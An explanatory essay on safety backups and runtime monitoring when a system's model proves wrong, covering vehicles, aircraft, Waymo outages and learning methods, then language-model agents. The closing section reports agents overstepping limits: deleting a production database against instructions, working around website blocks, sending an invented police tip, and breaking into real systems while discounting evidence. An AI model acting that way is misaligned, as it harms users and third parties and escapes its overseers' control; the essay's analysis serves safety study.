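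The simulations show why the planner has to prepare the fallback in advance. One drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. It slowed down on the near side, where it could still land safely, until it found a route that would let it land on the far side. A drone whose planner looked for a fallback only after vision failed had to crash-land on the road. These simulations used a monitor that detected failures perfectly.

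Sinha and colleagues tested the calibrated monitor on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. They had trained its vision network on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, then deployed it in conditions that included rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. False alarms were close to zero even with a 5% tolerance for missed faults. With a 10% tolerance, the aircraft never left the runway, and in more than 80% of the runs where the fallback took over, the aircraft would have failed without it.

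The calibration needed far fewer examples than the original training, which makes the method practical for a system moving to a new site. But although the method tolerates any error in vision, it assumes the equations of motion are correct apart from the stated disturbances. Snow can block a camera's view and make a runway slippery at the same time, which could undermine the braking fallback because it relies on grip.

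Cao and Bansal's more recent system does react to errors in a learned model of the motion, though without a formal guarantee. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose that a world model should also output which of its premises lack support and the chance of recovery after each action. A separate safety filter would then accept, change or reject the action. They would judge recovery relative to a specific backup controller, which is sensible because one backup may be able to handle a state that another cannot. They have not yet tested the proposal.

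### Choosing a response until the fault is found

A backup can respond in several ways during the interim period, and each can be dangerous in the wrong situation:

| Response | What it needs | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Working brakes, enough grip and a harmless place to stand | On a level crossing, in a fast traffic lane or in the path of an ambulance |
| Hold in place or circle | Enough energy and a stable position | When the fault lasts longer than the fuel or battery |
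| Continue with reduced speed or range | A fault that matters less at low speed | When the system can't detect obstacles, or when slow movement is itself a hazard |
| Follow a short verified plan | Predictions that hold until the plan ends | When other people move unexpectedly, or the plan relies on the falsified part of the model |
| Hand over to a person | Time, information and training | When the system leaves the recoverable set before the person understands the problem |

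Stopping would have been right for the Cruise taxi, but an aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air.

Holding position uses energy, so it is less safe than it seems. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's driverless cars became stranded in San Francisco traffic after a fireworks display. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), some ran out of power and needed towing. A legged robot may have to move before it can hold still. Ma and colleagues point out that a humanoid carrying a load on uncertain ground might first have to adjust its footing.

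Slowing down helps the delivery vehicle on ice. But it wouldn't make a camera detect a kind of pole it always misses, and a vehicle at walking pace on a main road could be hit from behind.

A short verified plan is often most useful for getting the system to a point where it can use one of the other responses. A car might use such a plan to leave a junction, then stop at the kerb and call for help. The plan must be ready before the alarm, as in Sinha and colleagues' method, because planning a route afterwards would require the model that has just failed.

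### When the backup relies on the falsified model

The main objection to backups is that they may depend on the same wrong model. After the alarm on the icy street, an emergency stop would need the grip that the alarm has just shown the road lacks. A monitor that still used 5 m/s² as the braking deceleration would wrongly classify a vehicle with a 10 m gap as recoverable.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, raise the same objection about perception. Many proposed safety systems for self-driving cars check the planned action against the main system's picture of the road. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, she won't be in that picture, so the check can't protect her.

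Some researchers would prefer a backup that does not use machine learning. This is feasible when the safety condition is simple. For example, conventional navigation software can tell whether a drone is about to leave its permitted airspace and steer it back. It is much harder for conventional software to assess a car's surroundings.

Automatic emergency braking is only a partial answer because forward collisions aren't the only danger. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against sideways collisions at intersections. Better perception would allow earlier and gentler responses, but it would reintroduce machine learning, which engineers can't fully verify.

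Using two differently designed systems helps less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. If each fails once in 10,000 uses and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no feasible amount of testing could establish independence at that level, and that some situations are hard for every system to interpret.

Physical backups can share an assumption too. Braking and steering around an obstacle both need the tyres to grip, so they are not independent. On ice that allows a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², moving 2 m to the side takes 1.4 seconds, in which a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s covers 14 m. That is less than the 25 m needed to stop, but more than the 10 m available, and the next lane would also have to be empty.

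### What weaker assumptions cost

A backup that assumes only 2 m/s² of braking would still work on the icy street. But the main controller must then always stay within that backup's recoverable set, even on dry roads. If detection and switching take 0.5 seconds, a vehicle moving at a steady 10 m/s needs a gap of 30 m.

If traffic allows a gap of only 10 m, the vehicle has to slow down. Its highest safe speed is the v that satisfies

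0.5v + v²/2b = 10.

The safe speed is 5.4 m/s for b = 2 m/s², little more than half the original speed, and 4 m/s for b = 1 m/s². No speed would be safe without some assumption about grip, so the developer has to decide how slippery a road to allow for.

Tying the braking assumption to an easily checked condition can make it less restrictive. The developer might assume 2 m/s² below 5 °C and 5 m/s² above it, which would let the vehicle drive normally for most of the year. But the backup would then also depend on the thermometer being accurate and on warm roads being free of oil and wet leaves. Measuring grip by occasional test braking would give better evidence, but only for the stretch of road where the vehicle braked.

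Nuclear power stations use backups in layers, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe. One system runs the plant, a second intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and a third, which engineers have verified most thoroughly, shuts it down. The second system can't guarantee safety, but it makes disruptive and expensive shutdowns rare. On the delivery vehicle, a middle layer could reduce speed as soon as a wheel slipped slightly, leaving the emergency brake for cases where slowing down was not enough.

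Sometimes it is better to change the task. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus that runs on its own track instead of sharing the road, so it no longer needs sophisticated AI to detect other traffic. The operator gives up flexibility but gains a backup that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

### Air France 447 and the surprised crew

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The French accident investigators, the BEA, found that the speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended. The readings were valid again after about a minute, but the two pilots in the cockpit suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand, at night, while the captain was on a rest break.

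The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and lasted 54 seconds. The crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the handover, killing all 228 people on board.

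The crew had a backup procedure for unreliable speed readings. It was to set a known nose angle and engine thrust, which keep the aircraft flying safely without a speed measurement. The crew did not use it, and the BEA found that they had received no training in it at high altitude.

The automation also handed over an aircraft that was harder to fly, because the loss of speed data had put the flight controls into a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The stall warning software treated the relevant sensor readings as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the aircraft was deeply stalled and very slow. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measured speed rose and the warning started again.

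When the backup is a person, the switching time in the timing condition includes the time they need to take the controls, understand the situation and choose the right action. If an aircraft can leave the recoverable set within a minute and the crew need two minutes to understand the fault, the handover is unsafe. An automatic backup could give the crew that time by holding the nose angle and thrust. It would need reliable measurements of the aircraft's attitude, but not of its speed.

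### The San Francisco power cut

According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), a Waymo car that is uncertain how to proceed contacts a remote operations team for advice, and the staff do not take control of the car. This avoids a sudden handover, but the car may have to wait for an answer.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars are designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can proceed, and the power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

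Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. The first lights failed at about noon, but no notable problems occurred for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for replies. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

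The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area during those 11 hours. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo notes that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA also says more than 1,500 cars stalled, but Waymo's figure of 1,593 counts stops, and one car can stop several times. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, also told the regulator about three events that affected the fire department.

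Waiting for confirmation is reasonable for one car at one dark junction, but it depends on a prompt answer. That assumption failed when hundreds of cars met the same condition, a problem that a test with a single car would never reveal. Suppose 20 staff take 30 seconds over each request, so they can answer 2,400 an hour. Waits are normally short at 2,000 requests an hour, but at 2,700, about 300 cars are waiting after an hour, and the next one will wait more than seven minutes.

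The self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". This distinction helps identify who should have acted sooner. But if the cars' safe response depends on remote staff, the number of staff is part of the backup, and the operator should test it along with the software.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. That may be difficult if the software and the remote staff treat every car separately.

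Waymo has made two changes that address the cause directly. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, so staff can detect a problem across the fleet and act on it sooner than they did in December. Waymo can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars there more context. The cars then send fewer requests, which reduces the load on staff, but they also handle more dark junctions without human help.

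According to SFCTA, Waymo told city officials at a March 2026 hearing that it had also given its emergency-hotline staff more training and introduced a system for prioritizing problems. Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars, so outsiders can't estimate how large a surge the backup could now handle.

Flooding, another condition that can affect many cars at once, stopped the service again on 18 November 2026. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. A smaller fleet limits how many cars can need help at once, even when nobody knows in advance which assumption the storm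 will break. An operator could go further and never have more cars in one area than its remote staff and recovery crews could handle if every car stopped at once.

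## Continuing to act while the correct model is unknown

A backup controller can often keep a system safe only for a short time. An aeroplane in a holding circle has to land before its fuel runs out, and a delivery vehicle driving slowly along an icy street still has to brake at the next crossing. Some errors also show up only when the system acts. The system may therefore have to act before it has a model it can trust. It can allow for a wider range of outcomes, keep several candidate models and take only actions that are safe in all of them, or ask for help.

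### Widening the error bound and restricting behaviour

After the alarm on the icy street, the simplest correction is to lower the planner's worst-case braking deceleration from 5 to 2 m/s². The vehicle can then stop within a 10 m gap only from √(2 × 2 × 10) ≈ 6.3 m/s or less. (The earlier limit of 5.4 m/s was lower because it included half a second for detection and switching, which a vehicle that already plans for ice doesn't need.) The vehicle can keep driving at about 63% of its former speed, whether ice or worn brakes caused the alarm. But the 2 m/s² estimate comes from a single stop. If the next patch of road allows only 1 m/s², the speed limit should be 4.5 m/s, so the new bound needs as much monitoring as the old one did.

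*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that revises its bound in flight and keeps checking it. The system starts from simple equations of motion and adds an unknown term, the disturbance, for everything the equations leave out. A Gaussian process uses the residuals to estimate the disturbance in each state, with a 95% range. A second calculation assumes the disturbance always takes the worst value in that range, and gives each state a safety value V, which is roughly the system's smallest future distance from failure under the best possible controller. Where V is positive, a learning controller may take any action. At the edge of that region, a safe controller takes over, as in other forms of runtime assurance.

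Recalculating V can take seconds or minutes, and the range may turn out to be wrong before the recalculation finishes. The software therefore updates the Gaussian process with each new measurement and computes λ, the probability that the disturbance in the current state lies within the range used to calculate the latest V. Just after a recalculation, λ is 95%. If new measurements then shift the estimate by one standard deviation without reducing its uncertainty, λ falls to 83%, and a shift of two standard deviations lowers it to 48%. When λ drops below a threshold chosen by the designer, the safe controller takes over, even if the system is far from the edge, and steers it towards states with a higher V. This shrinks the region in which the learning controller may act. The learning controller regains control when λ recovers.

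The guarantee covers only the current state, where the safe controller maintains or raises V with a probability of at least λ. Fisac and colleagues also prove that if the range is correct everywhere along a contour of equal V, the safe controller can keep the system inside that contour indefinitely, however wrong the model is further out. A partly falsified model can therefore still be useful. But checking a whole contour requires computing a joint probability over many states, and existing numerical methods could handle only about 25 at a time, so the researchers checked only the current state in flight.

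In tests of the system, quadrotors had to follow a changing target height without touching the floor or ceiling. The first flight used only the basic override, with a fixed range of ±1.5 m/s². The learning controller started untrained in mid-air, so the quadrotor fell until the safe controller applied full thrust near the floor. Under the learning controller, the quadrotor began to climb after about 40 seconds and roughly followed the target after 60. The overrides slowed learning because measurements made under the safe controller give little information about how the learning controller's commands would have worked. For the same reason, an operator who relies on overrides while the correct model is unknown may prolong that period.

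In the second flight, the quadrotor recalculated its disturbance range from only 10 seconds of data, and the new range was too narrow. Measured disturbances soon came close to the range's limits, λ fell, and the safe controller repeatedly stopped the quadrotor from following the target down to low altitude. The quadrotor then recalculated the range from 20 seconds of data and resumed following the target, and λ caused no further overrides.

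For the third flight, the researchers put a fan on the floor, angled slightly upwards, and switched it on after about 45 seconds. With the check on λ, the quadrotor detected the discrepancy near the floor and stayed out of the airflow. Without the check, it hit the floor several times.

The fan test is the closest of the three to a model being proved wrong while in use. It went beyond the theory, which assumes that the disturbance depends only on the state, because the fan changed the disturbance in the same states partway through the flight. The test was also favourable, because climbing is the right response to almost any trouble near the floor, whereas a car on ice has no comparable direction of escape.

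V becomes much harder to calculate as the number of state variables grows, and the quadrotor model had only two, height and vertical speed. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) reduced the average update time from 2.60 to 0.13 seconds in simulation. That figure is for periods when the disturbance had not shifted, but the interim period normally begins with a shift.

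### Taking only actions that every candidate allows

A single wide bound treats every possibility alike, even when the developer can list the likely explanations. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) prepare a set of candidate models before deployment and discard the wrong ones during operation. Each candidate contains equations for the environment, a control program, and a proof that the program keeps the system safe in that environment.

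Writing a separate proof for each candidate would be slow, so Fulton and Platzer edit a model and its proof together. They call such an edit a verification-preserving model update. It takes a model and the script that proves it safe, and produces a new model with a script that proves the new one safe. Their library includes updates that:

- replace the symbol for maximum braking with a measured value, in both the model and the proof
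- add an unknown disturbance to the equations, make the controller's conditions stricter to match, and adapt the proof
- turn a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, require the controller to avoid the whole circle, and add proof steps about circular motion
- replace a worst-case limit with a closer approximation, and prove that the approximation is still a valid limit
- build equations, a controller and a proof from recorded data and a safety condition, without any initial model.

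The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the new proofs, so a faulty edit should make a proof fail. However, each proof holds only for its own model.

In operation, the program repeats three steps. It discards every candidate whose ModelPlex monitor rejects the latest transition, finds the actions that all the remaining candidates allow, and lets a learning algorithm choose among them. The delivery vehicle might start with these candidates:

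| Candidate | Deceleration under full braking | Highest safe speed with a 10 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 5–7 m/s² | 10 m/s |
| Wet road | 3–5 m/s² | 7.7 m/s |
| Ice | 2–3 m/s² | 6.3 m/s |

The vehicle must stay at or below 6.3 m/s while ice remains possible. Braking to a full stop once at 6 m/s² rules out both ice and a wet road, and the limit rises to 10 m/s. Discarding models therefore gives the system more freedom, which is a reason to look for evidence against them. Fulton and Platzer's second algorithm sometimes requires an action that will distinguish between candidate models, provided that it is permitted under all of them.

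The system provably stays safe if one of the original candidates is accurate and there is always at least one action that every remaining candidate allows. The accurate candidate's monitor never rejects a real transition, so this candidate stays in the set, and every action the system takes is safe according to it.

Both conditions can fail. If the vehicle must brake hard to avoid an obstacle under one candidate, but the truck behind could not stop in time under another, no action is safe under both. The first condition also requires the same candidate to remain accurate. A vehicle that has ruled out ice on one street would not account for it on the next. Fulton and Platzer address this by restoring the full set of candidates when a simulated car moves from one task to the next, in their case from a junction to a pedestrian crossing. The delivery vehicle could do the same on every new street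 and whenever the temperature drops.

In their main experiment, a simulated car followed another while its acceleration was distorted by an unknown factor that changed only between episodes. Over 1,000 episodes of at most 100 steps, the car never crashed using their method, while it crashed 204 times and earned less reward using their earlier one. The list of candidate factors included the true one, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't test what happens when the list is incomplete.

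### When no candidate survives

In Fulton and Platzer's pseudocode, an action is available if every remaining candidate model allows it. If no candidates remain, every action meets this condition, so a program that followed the pseudocode literally would lift all restrictions. Fulton and Platzer do not discuss this case, and a developer has to handle it separately.

The set of candidate models may be empty because the vehicle drove from a dry street onto an icy one and the program did not restore the candidate for ice, or because a faulty sensor reading eliminated the accurate model. Either way, the program can restore the original list and test each candidate against only the latest, cross-checked observations. If a candidate fits them, the vehicle can continue under that candidate's restrictions.

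If no candidate fits the observations, as when the vehicle brakes at only 1 m/s², even the strictest limit in the table is too high, and the vehicle needs a backup that assumes less than any of the candidates. Set-membership tests reveal the same problem when they rule out every parameter value. A single remaining candidate also warrants some suspicion, because observations may not have tested it yet.

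### A Bayesian limit on the probability of harm

Discarding a model outright is risky when observations are noisy. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes keeping a probability for each candidate model, which it calls a theory. Each theory starts with a prior probability. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's probability by the probability that theory gave to the observation, then rescales the results into posterior probabilities that add up to 1. Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and a guardrail rejects the action if the risk is too high.

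Averaging the theories' predictions can hide a danger. Suppose the theory that the street is icy has a posterior probability of 1% and predicts that the vehicle will certainly collide if it drives at 10 m/s with a 10 m gap, while all the other theories predict no collision. The average risk is 1%, so a guardrail with a limit of 5% would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest risk predicted by any theory that is still plausible, which here is 100%.

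To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by posterior. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If

α < δ × (prior of the true theory),

then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always among those kept. The true probability of harm is then never higher than the guardrail's figure. The observations need not be independent, and their distribution may change over time, as long as the true theory describes the change.

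The proof uses Ville's inequality. When the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its posterior cannot grow in expectation, so the chance that the posterior ever falls below δ times the prior is at most δ. The guardrail keeps the true theory while its posterior stays above α, because the combined posterior in the rule is never more than 1.

This guarantee can make a system very cautious. Bengio and colleagues simulated an agent that repeatedly chose one of ten actions to earn rewards, in an environment that "exploded" if a single reward was too high. The agent did not know which of 1,024 equally probable settings determined the rewards. For δ = 5%, the theorem requires α below about 0.00005. They ran 10,000 episodes for each configuration of the guardrail. Values of α near 0 blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. Values near 1 allowed frequent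 explosions. Intermediate values performed about as well as simple averaging.

### What happens when every theory is wrong

The condition on α requires the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. If the true theory is not among those considered, no positive α satisfies the condition, and the bound provides no guarantee.

How the theories fail determines what the operator then sees. If they all give the observations zero probability, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, and Bengio and colleagues say that the posterior is undefined. The program can at least detect this and call the backup.

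The situation is more dangerous if the theories give the observations a tiny but positive probability. Suppose the vehicle has only two theories, equally probable at first. Both predict normally distributed decelerations with a standard deviation of 0.39 m/s², one around 6 m/s² for a dry road and the other around 4 m/s² for a wet road. A stop on ice at 2 m/s² is about ten standard deviations from the first prediction and five from the second. Both theories fit badly, but the wet-road theory fits more than 10¹⁷ times better, so its posterior probability rises to almost 100%. Under that theory, the risk of needing more than 20 m to stop from 10 m/s is about 0.006%. The guardrail would therefore approve a 20 m gap, although the vehicle needs 25 m to stop on the ice.

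Bayes' rule compares theories only with each other, so the system also needs to test whether any of them fits. A betting test against the whole set of theories could do this. The developer could also add a catch-all theory, with a prior of 1%, under which every deceleration from 0 to 12 m/s² is equally probable and only the backup's actions are safe. After the stop at 2 m/s², the catch-all's posterior would be about 99.9%, and the guardrail would reject every action except the backup's. The theorem still wouldn't apply, because the catch-all isn't the true theory either, but the system would fail more safely.

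Bengio and colleagues note that one of their results for independent data can be adapted to cases where the true theory is not among those considered. The posterior then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. This does not show that acting on those theories avoids harm, because the theory with the best overall predictions may still be wrong about a rare, harmful event.

An online critique, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, calls the results genuine but argues that developers cannot verify the assumption behind them independently of the guarantee it supports. If the true theory is missing, the guarantee disappears entirely rather than gradually. To confirm that the theory is present, a developer would have to show that the system's world model is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was meant to solve.

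Bengio and colleagues state the assumption and suggest a partial answer. They hope to derive bounds from partial theories, which explain only what matters for a particular decision, so that no theory has to be right about the whole world. For the vehicle, a theory of braking would be enough to choose a gap, and a developer can cover the possible values of one deceleration far more thoroughly than every feature of a city. They list this as an open problem, and even the critique describes the mathematical gaps as tractable in principle.

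The critique is right that nobody can verify the assumption in advance for a system with open-ended tasks. But observations during operation can falsify it, which makes it more useful than an assumption nobody can check. The remaining weakness is that the evidence may arrive only with the first harmful action.

### Probing the brakes on ice

Gentle braking does not reveal ice, so to test for it the vehicle has to brake hard enough to exceed the grip available on ice. Half a second of braking at a commanded 4 m/s² would slow it by 2 m/s on a dry road but by only 1 m/s on ice that allows 2 m/s². The test is risky because the tyres have no grip left for steering during that half-second on ice.

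The danger of testing the road's grip depends largely on where and when the vehicle does it. At 10 m/s, the vehicle needs 25 m of clear road to stop if the street is icy, but at 5 m/s it needs only 6.25 m. A slow test on an empty, straight street shows almost as much about the grip as a faster one, though only for that stretch of road.

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into a general method. The developer needs a rough model, reliable confidence intervals for its error, and a backup controller that is safe within a known region. At each step, the planner makes one plan for learning or the task and another for returning to that region. Both plans begin with the same command, much as in Sinha and colleagues' method, and the return plan must work for every error within the intervals.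 The system is then safe with high probability throughout its operation, not just at each step. But if the alarm has just shown that the confidence intervals are wrong, the developer has to widen them before relying on the method.

A backup also limits what the system can learn. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) presents a method that gradually expands the set of control policies that are safe under every model still possible. The method cannot reach a safe policy if every path to it passes through policies that might be unsafe. For example, an aircraft may be safe both when hovering and when flying on its wings, but if its model of the transition is wrong, it cannot safely learn one mode from the other. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) has the system switch to a known safe policy whenever model uncertainty makes an action look unsafe. The system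 can therefore reject safe actions for lack of knowledge, which the paper's analysis has to account for.

When no backup exists, the system has to learn a safe action before it reaches danger. *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the developer knows a barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. A command is acceptable if h does not fall too fast as it approaches zero. The system estimates the effect of each command with a Gaussian process and normally subtracts a margin for uncertainty.

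If no command passes, the program adds the margin instead of subtracting it and tries the command with the best optimistic estimate. Either the command works well, or its result makes the model more accurate. Capone and colleagues also assume a known limit on how fast the system's state can change, which gives a minimum time before the state reaches the boundary. They prove that if the program takes enough measurements in that time, it will, with high probability, find an acceptable command before the state reaches the boundary.

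In simulation, a program controlling a car with no prior model of its dynamics could always find a certified command after about the first six seconds, and one controlling a quadrotor could after two. Neither vehicle left the safe region. The programs took measurements at intervals as short as 0.00001 seconds. In further tests with less frequent measurements, some runs failed, though fewer than with random commands.

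Even this method needs some knowledge of the brakes. The car's barrier function required a gap of at least 1.8 seconds of travel to the vehicle in front. If that vehicle were stationary, a car travelling at 10 m/s with exactly the minimum gap would have to decelerate at about 5.6 m/s² to stay within the limit. On ice that allows only 2 m/s², no command could achieve this, however quickly the car learned.

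### Asking a mentor

Someone else may already know the safe action. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do at any step. They define catastrophe as any irreparable harm. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities over all steps is the agent's chance of avoiding it altogether. They compare this chance with the mentor's.

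They first show that if an agent asks its mentor for help in an ever smaller share of steps, and the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. In their construction, situations fall into many separate groups, and the agent can't use the right action in one group to work out the right action in another. For example, there might be 10,000 groups, with each mistake carrying an average 0.0025% risk of catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 times learns the right action for at most a tenth of the groups and guesses in the rest. Over a million steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at best about one in 77,000.

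The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. It also requires "local generalization", meaning that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but asks for help unless it has seen the mentor choose the action it is about to take in a similar enough situation. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the risk from each. As the number of steps grows, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe and the fraction of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero.

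An agent that avoids catastrophe may still achieve nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the guarantee to earning reward when some actions are irreversible. In its example, one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which without trying one, but it can ask a mentor who knows. The paper proves that the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, without resets or prior knowledge of the environment.

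The algorithm may require too many questions to be practical. The number of questions grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would require questions in about 3% of steps with one dimension and 53% with ten. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that data collected beforehand could reduce the number of questions.

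The paper also acknowledges that the method needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. If the measure compared camera images, an agent on thin ice would judge the ice to be similar to a wet road. It would then follow advice meant for the road, without asking anyone for help, until a failed prediction triggered the alarm.

The mentor's policy is also fixed, so the same input always gets the same answer. If the street has frozen and the inputs don't include its temperature, the stored answers are out of date. After an alarm, the system should stop using stored answers for the affected situations and ask the mentor again. If a cold night triggers the alarm in hundreds of vehicles, their questions will all reach the mentors at once, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco power cut. Each vehicle then needs a safe way to wait for an answer.

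## Language-model agents that meet evidence against their assumptions

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing actions, such as running a command or filling in a web form, and reading the results. It usually has no explicit transition rule for a monitor to check. Its predictions about its surroundings draw on three things:

- knowledge in the model's weights, such as how a cloud provider's delete command normally works, which dates from training
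- assumptions in its instructions, such as having no internet access
- the record of earlier tool results, such as a list of files, which goes out of date when someone changes the files.

These usually have no numerical error bound. But many of an agent's assumptions are all-or-nothing claims, which work like hard bounds because one contrary observation can refute them. For example, a reply from a real outside server refutes the claim that the agent has no internet access. As with the vehicle's wheel-speed sensor, this holds only if the observation is reliable, and an agent can dismiss the reply as part of a simulation.

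### A deletion based on a guess

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, along with the database's volume-level backups. The agent, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, did this in nine seconds with a single call to the cloud provider Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026).

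The agent was doing a routine task in the staging (testing) environment when it ran into a problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked which environments used the volume or read Railway's documentation. Its instructions also prohibited destructive or irreversible commands without the user's approval.

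A language model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. But if the agent did guess, it met no evidence against its assumption before acting because it never looked for any. The deletion was the first test of that assumption.

The newest backup PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. Railway helped recover the lost data, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours.

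### Agents that continued when they should have stopped

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which agents met evidence against their assumptions. An agent starts a task assuming it can finish by permitted means. When a website blocks access or requires a fee, that assumption is in doubt, and the agent should stop or ask. In these cases, the agents worked around the restriction. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, although Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

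Anthropic uses the term "persistence" for an agent continuing when it meets a barrier. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company says persistence accounts for most of the behaviours in its report. The report covers only cases in which something went wrong, so that share doesn't show how often agents persist when they meet a barrier. Calculating that rate would also require a count of the runs in which the agent met a barrier and stopped.

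Anthropic assigned Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the agent invented a tip and sent it.

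Anthropic interprets this as the agent only producing example content. If so, the agent was treating the form as practice material, although the page showed that the form belonged to a police department and concerned a real death. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. The agent sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September.

### Experiments with altered evidence

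The most detailed experiments on how agents respond to contrary evidence come from an assessment Anthropic published in September 2026, after four more serious incidents. In each, a Claude model was doing a security exercise that required it to retrieve hidden data from a practice machine. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into real systems.

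Anthropic studied three of the incidents in depth. It restarted the models from points partway through the original runs, changed the evidence in front of them and observed what they did next:

| Model | Its working assumption | In the incident | When restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | Continued | Clearer signs of a real network made little difference; only unambiguous evidence stopped it |
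| Internal research model | It had reached a full replica of the internet | Stopped when it realised its mistake | Continued the attack in most runs |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company but part of the exercise | Continued | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed |

The three models failed at different points. Mythos 5 discounted the evidence. The research model tested at length whether the internet was real but drew the wrong conclusion. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but almost never questioned whether it was allowed to attack the company.

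Bayes' rule shows how discounting evidence can keep an agent from correcting a wrong assumption. Suppose an agent starts with a 95% probability that its surroundings are simulated, and each sign of a real network is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The probability of a simulation should fall to 41% after three signs and 2.5% after six. But if the agent decides that each sign is just as likely in a good simulation, the probability stays at 95% however many it sees.

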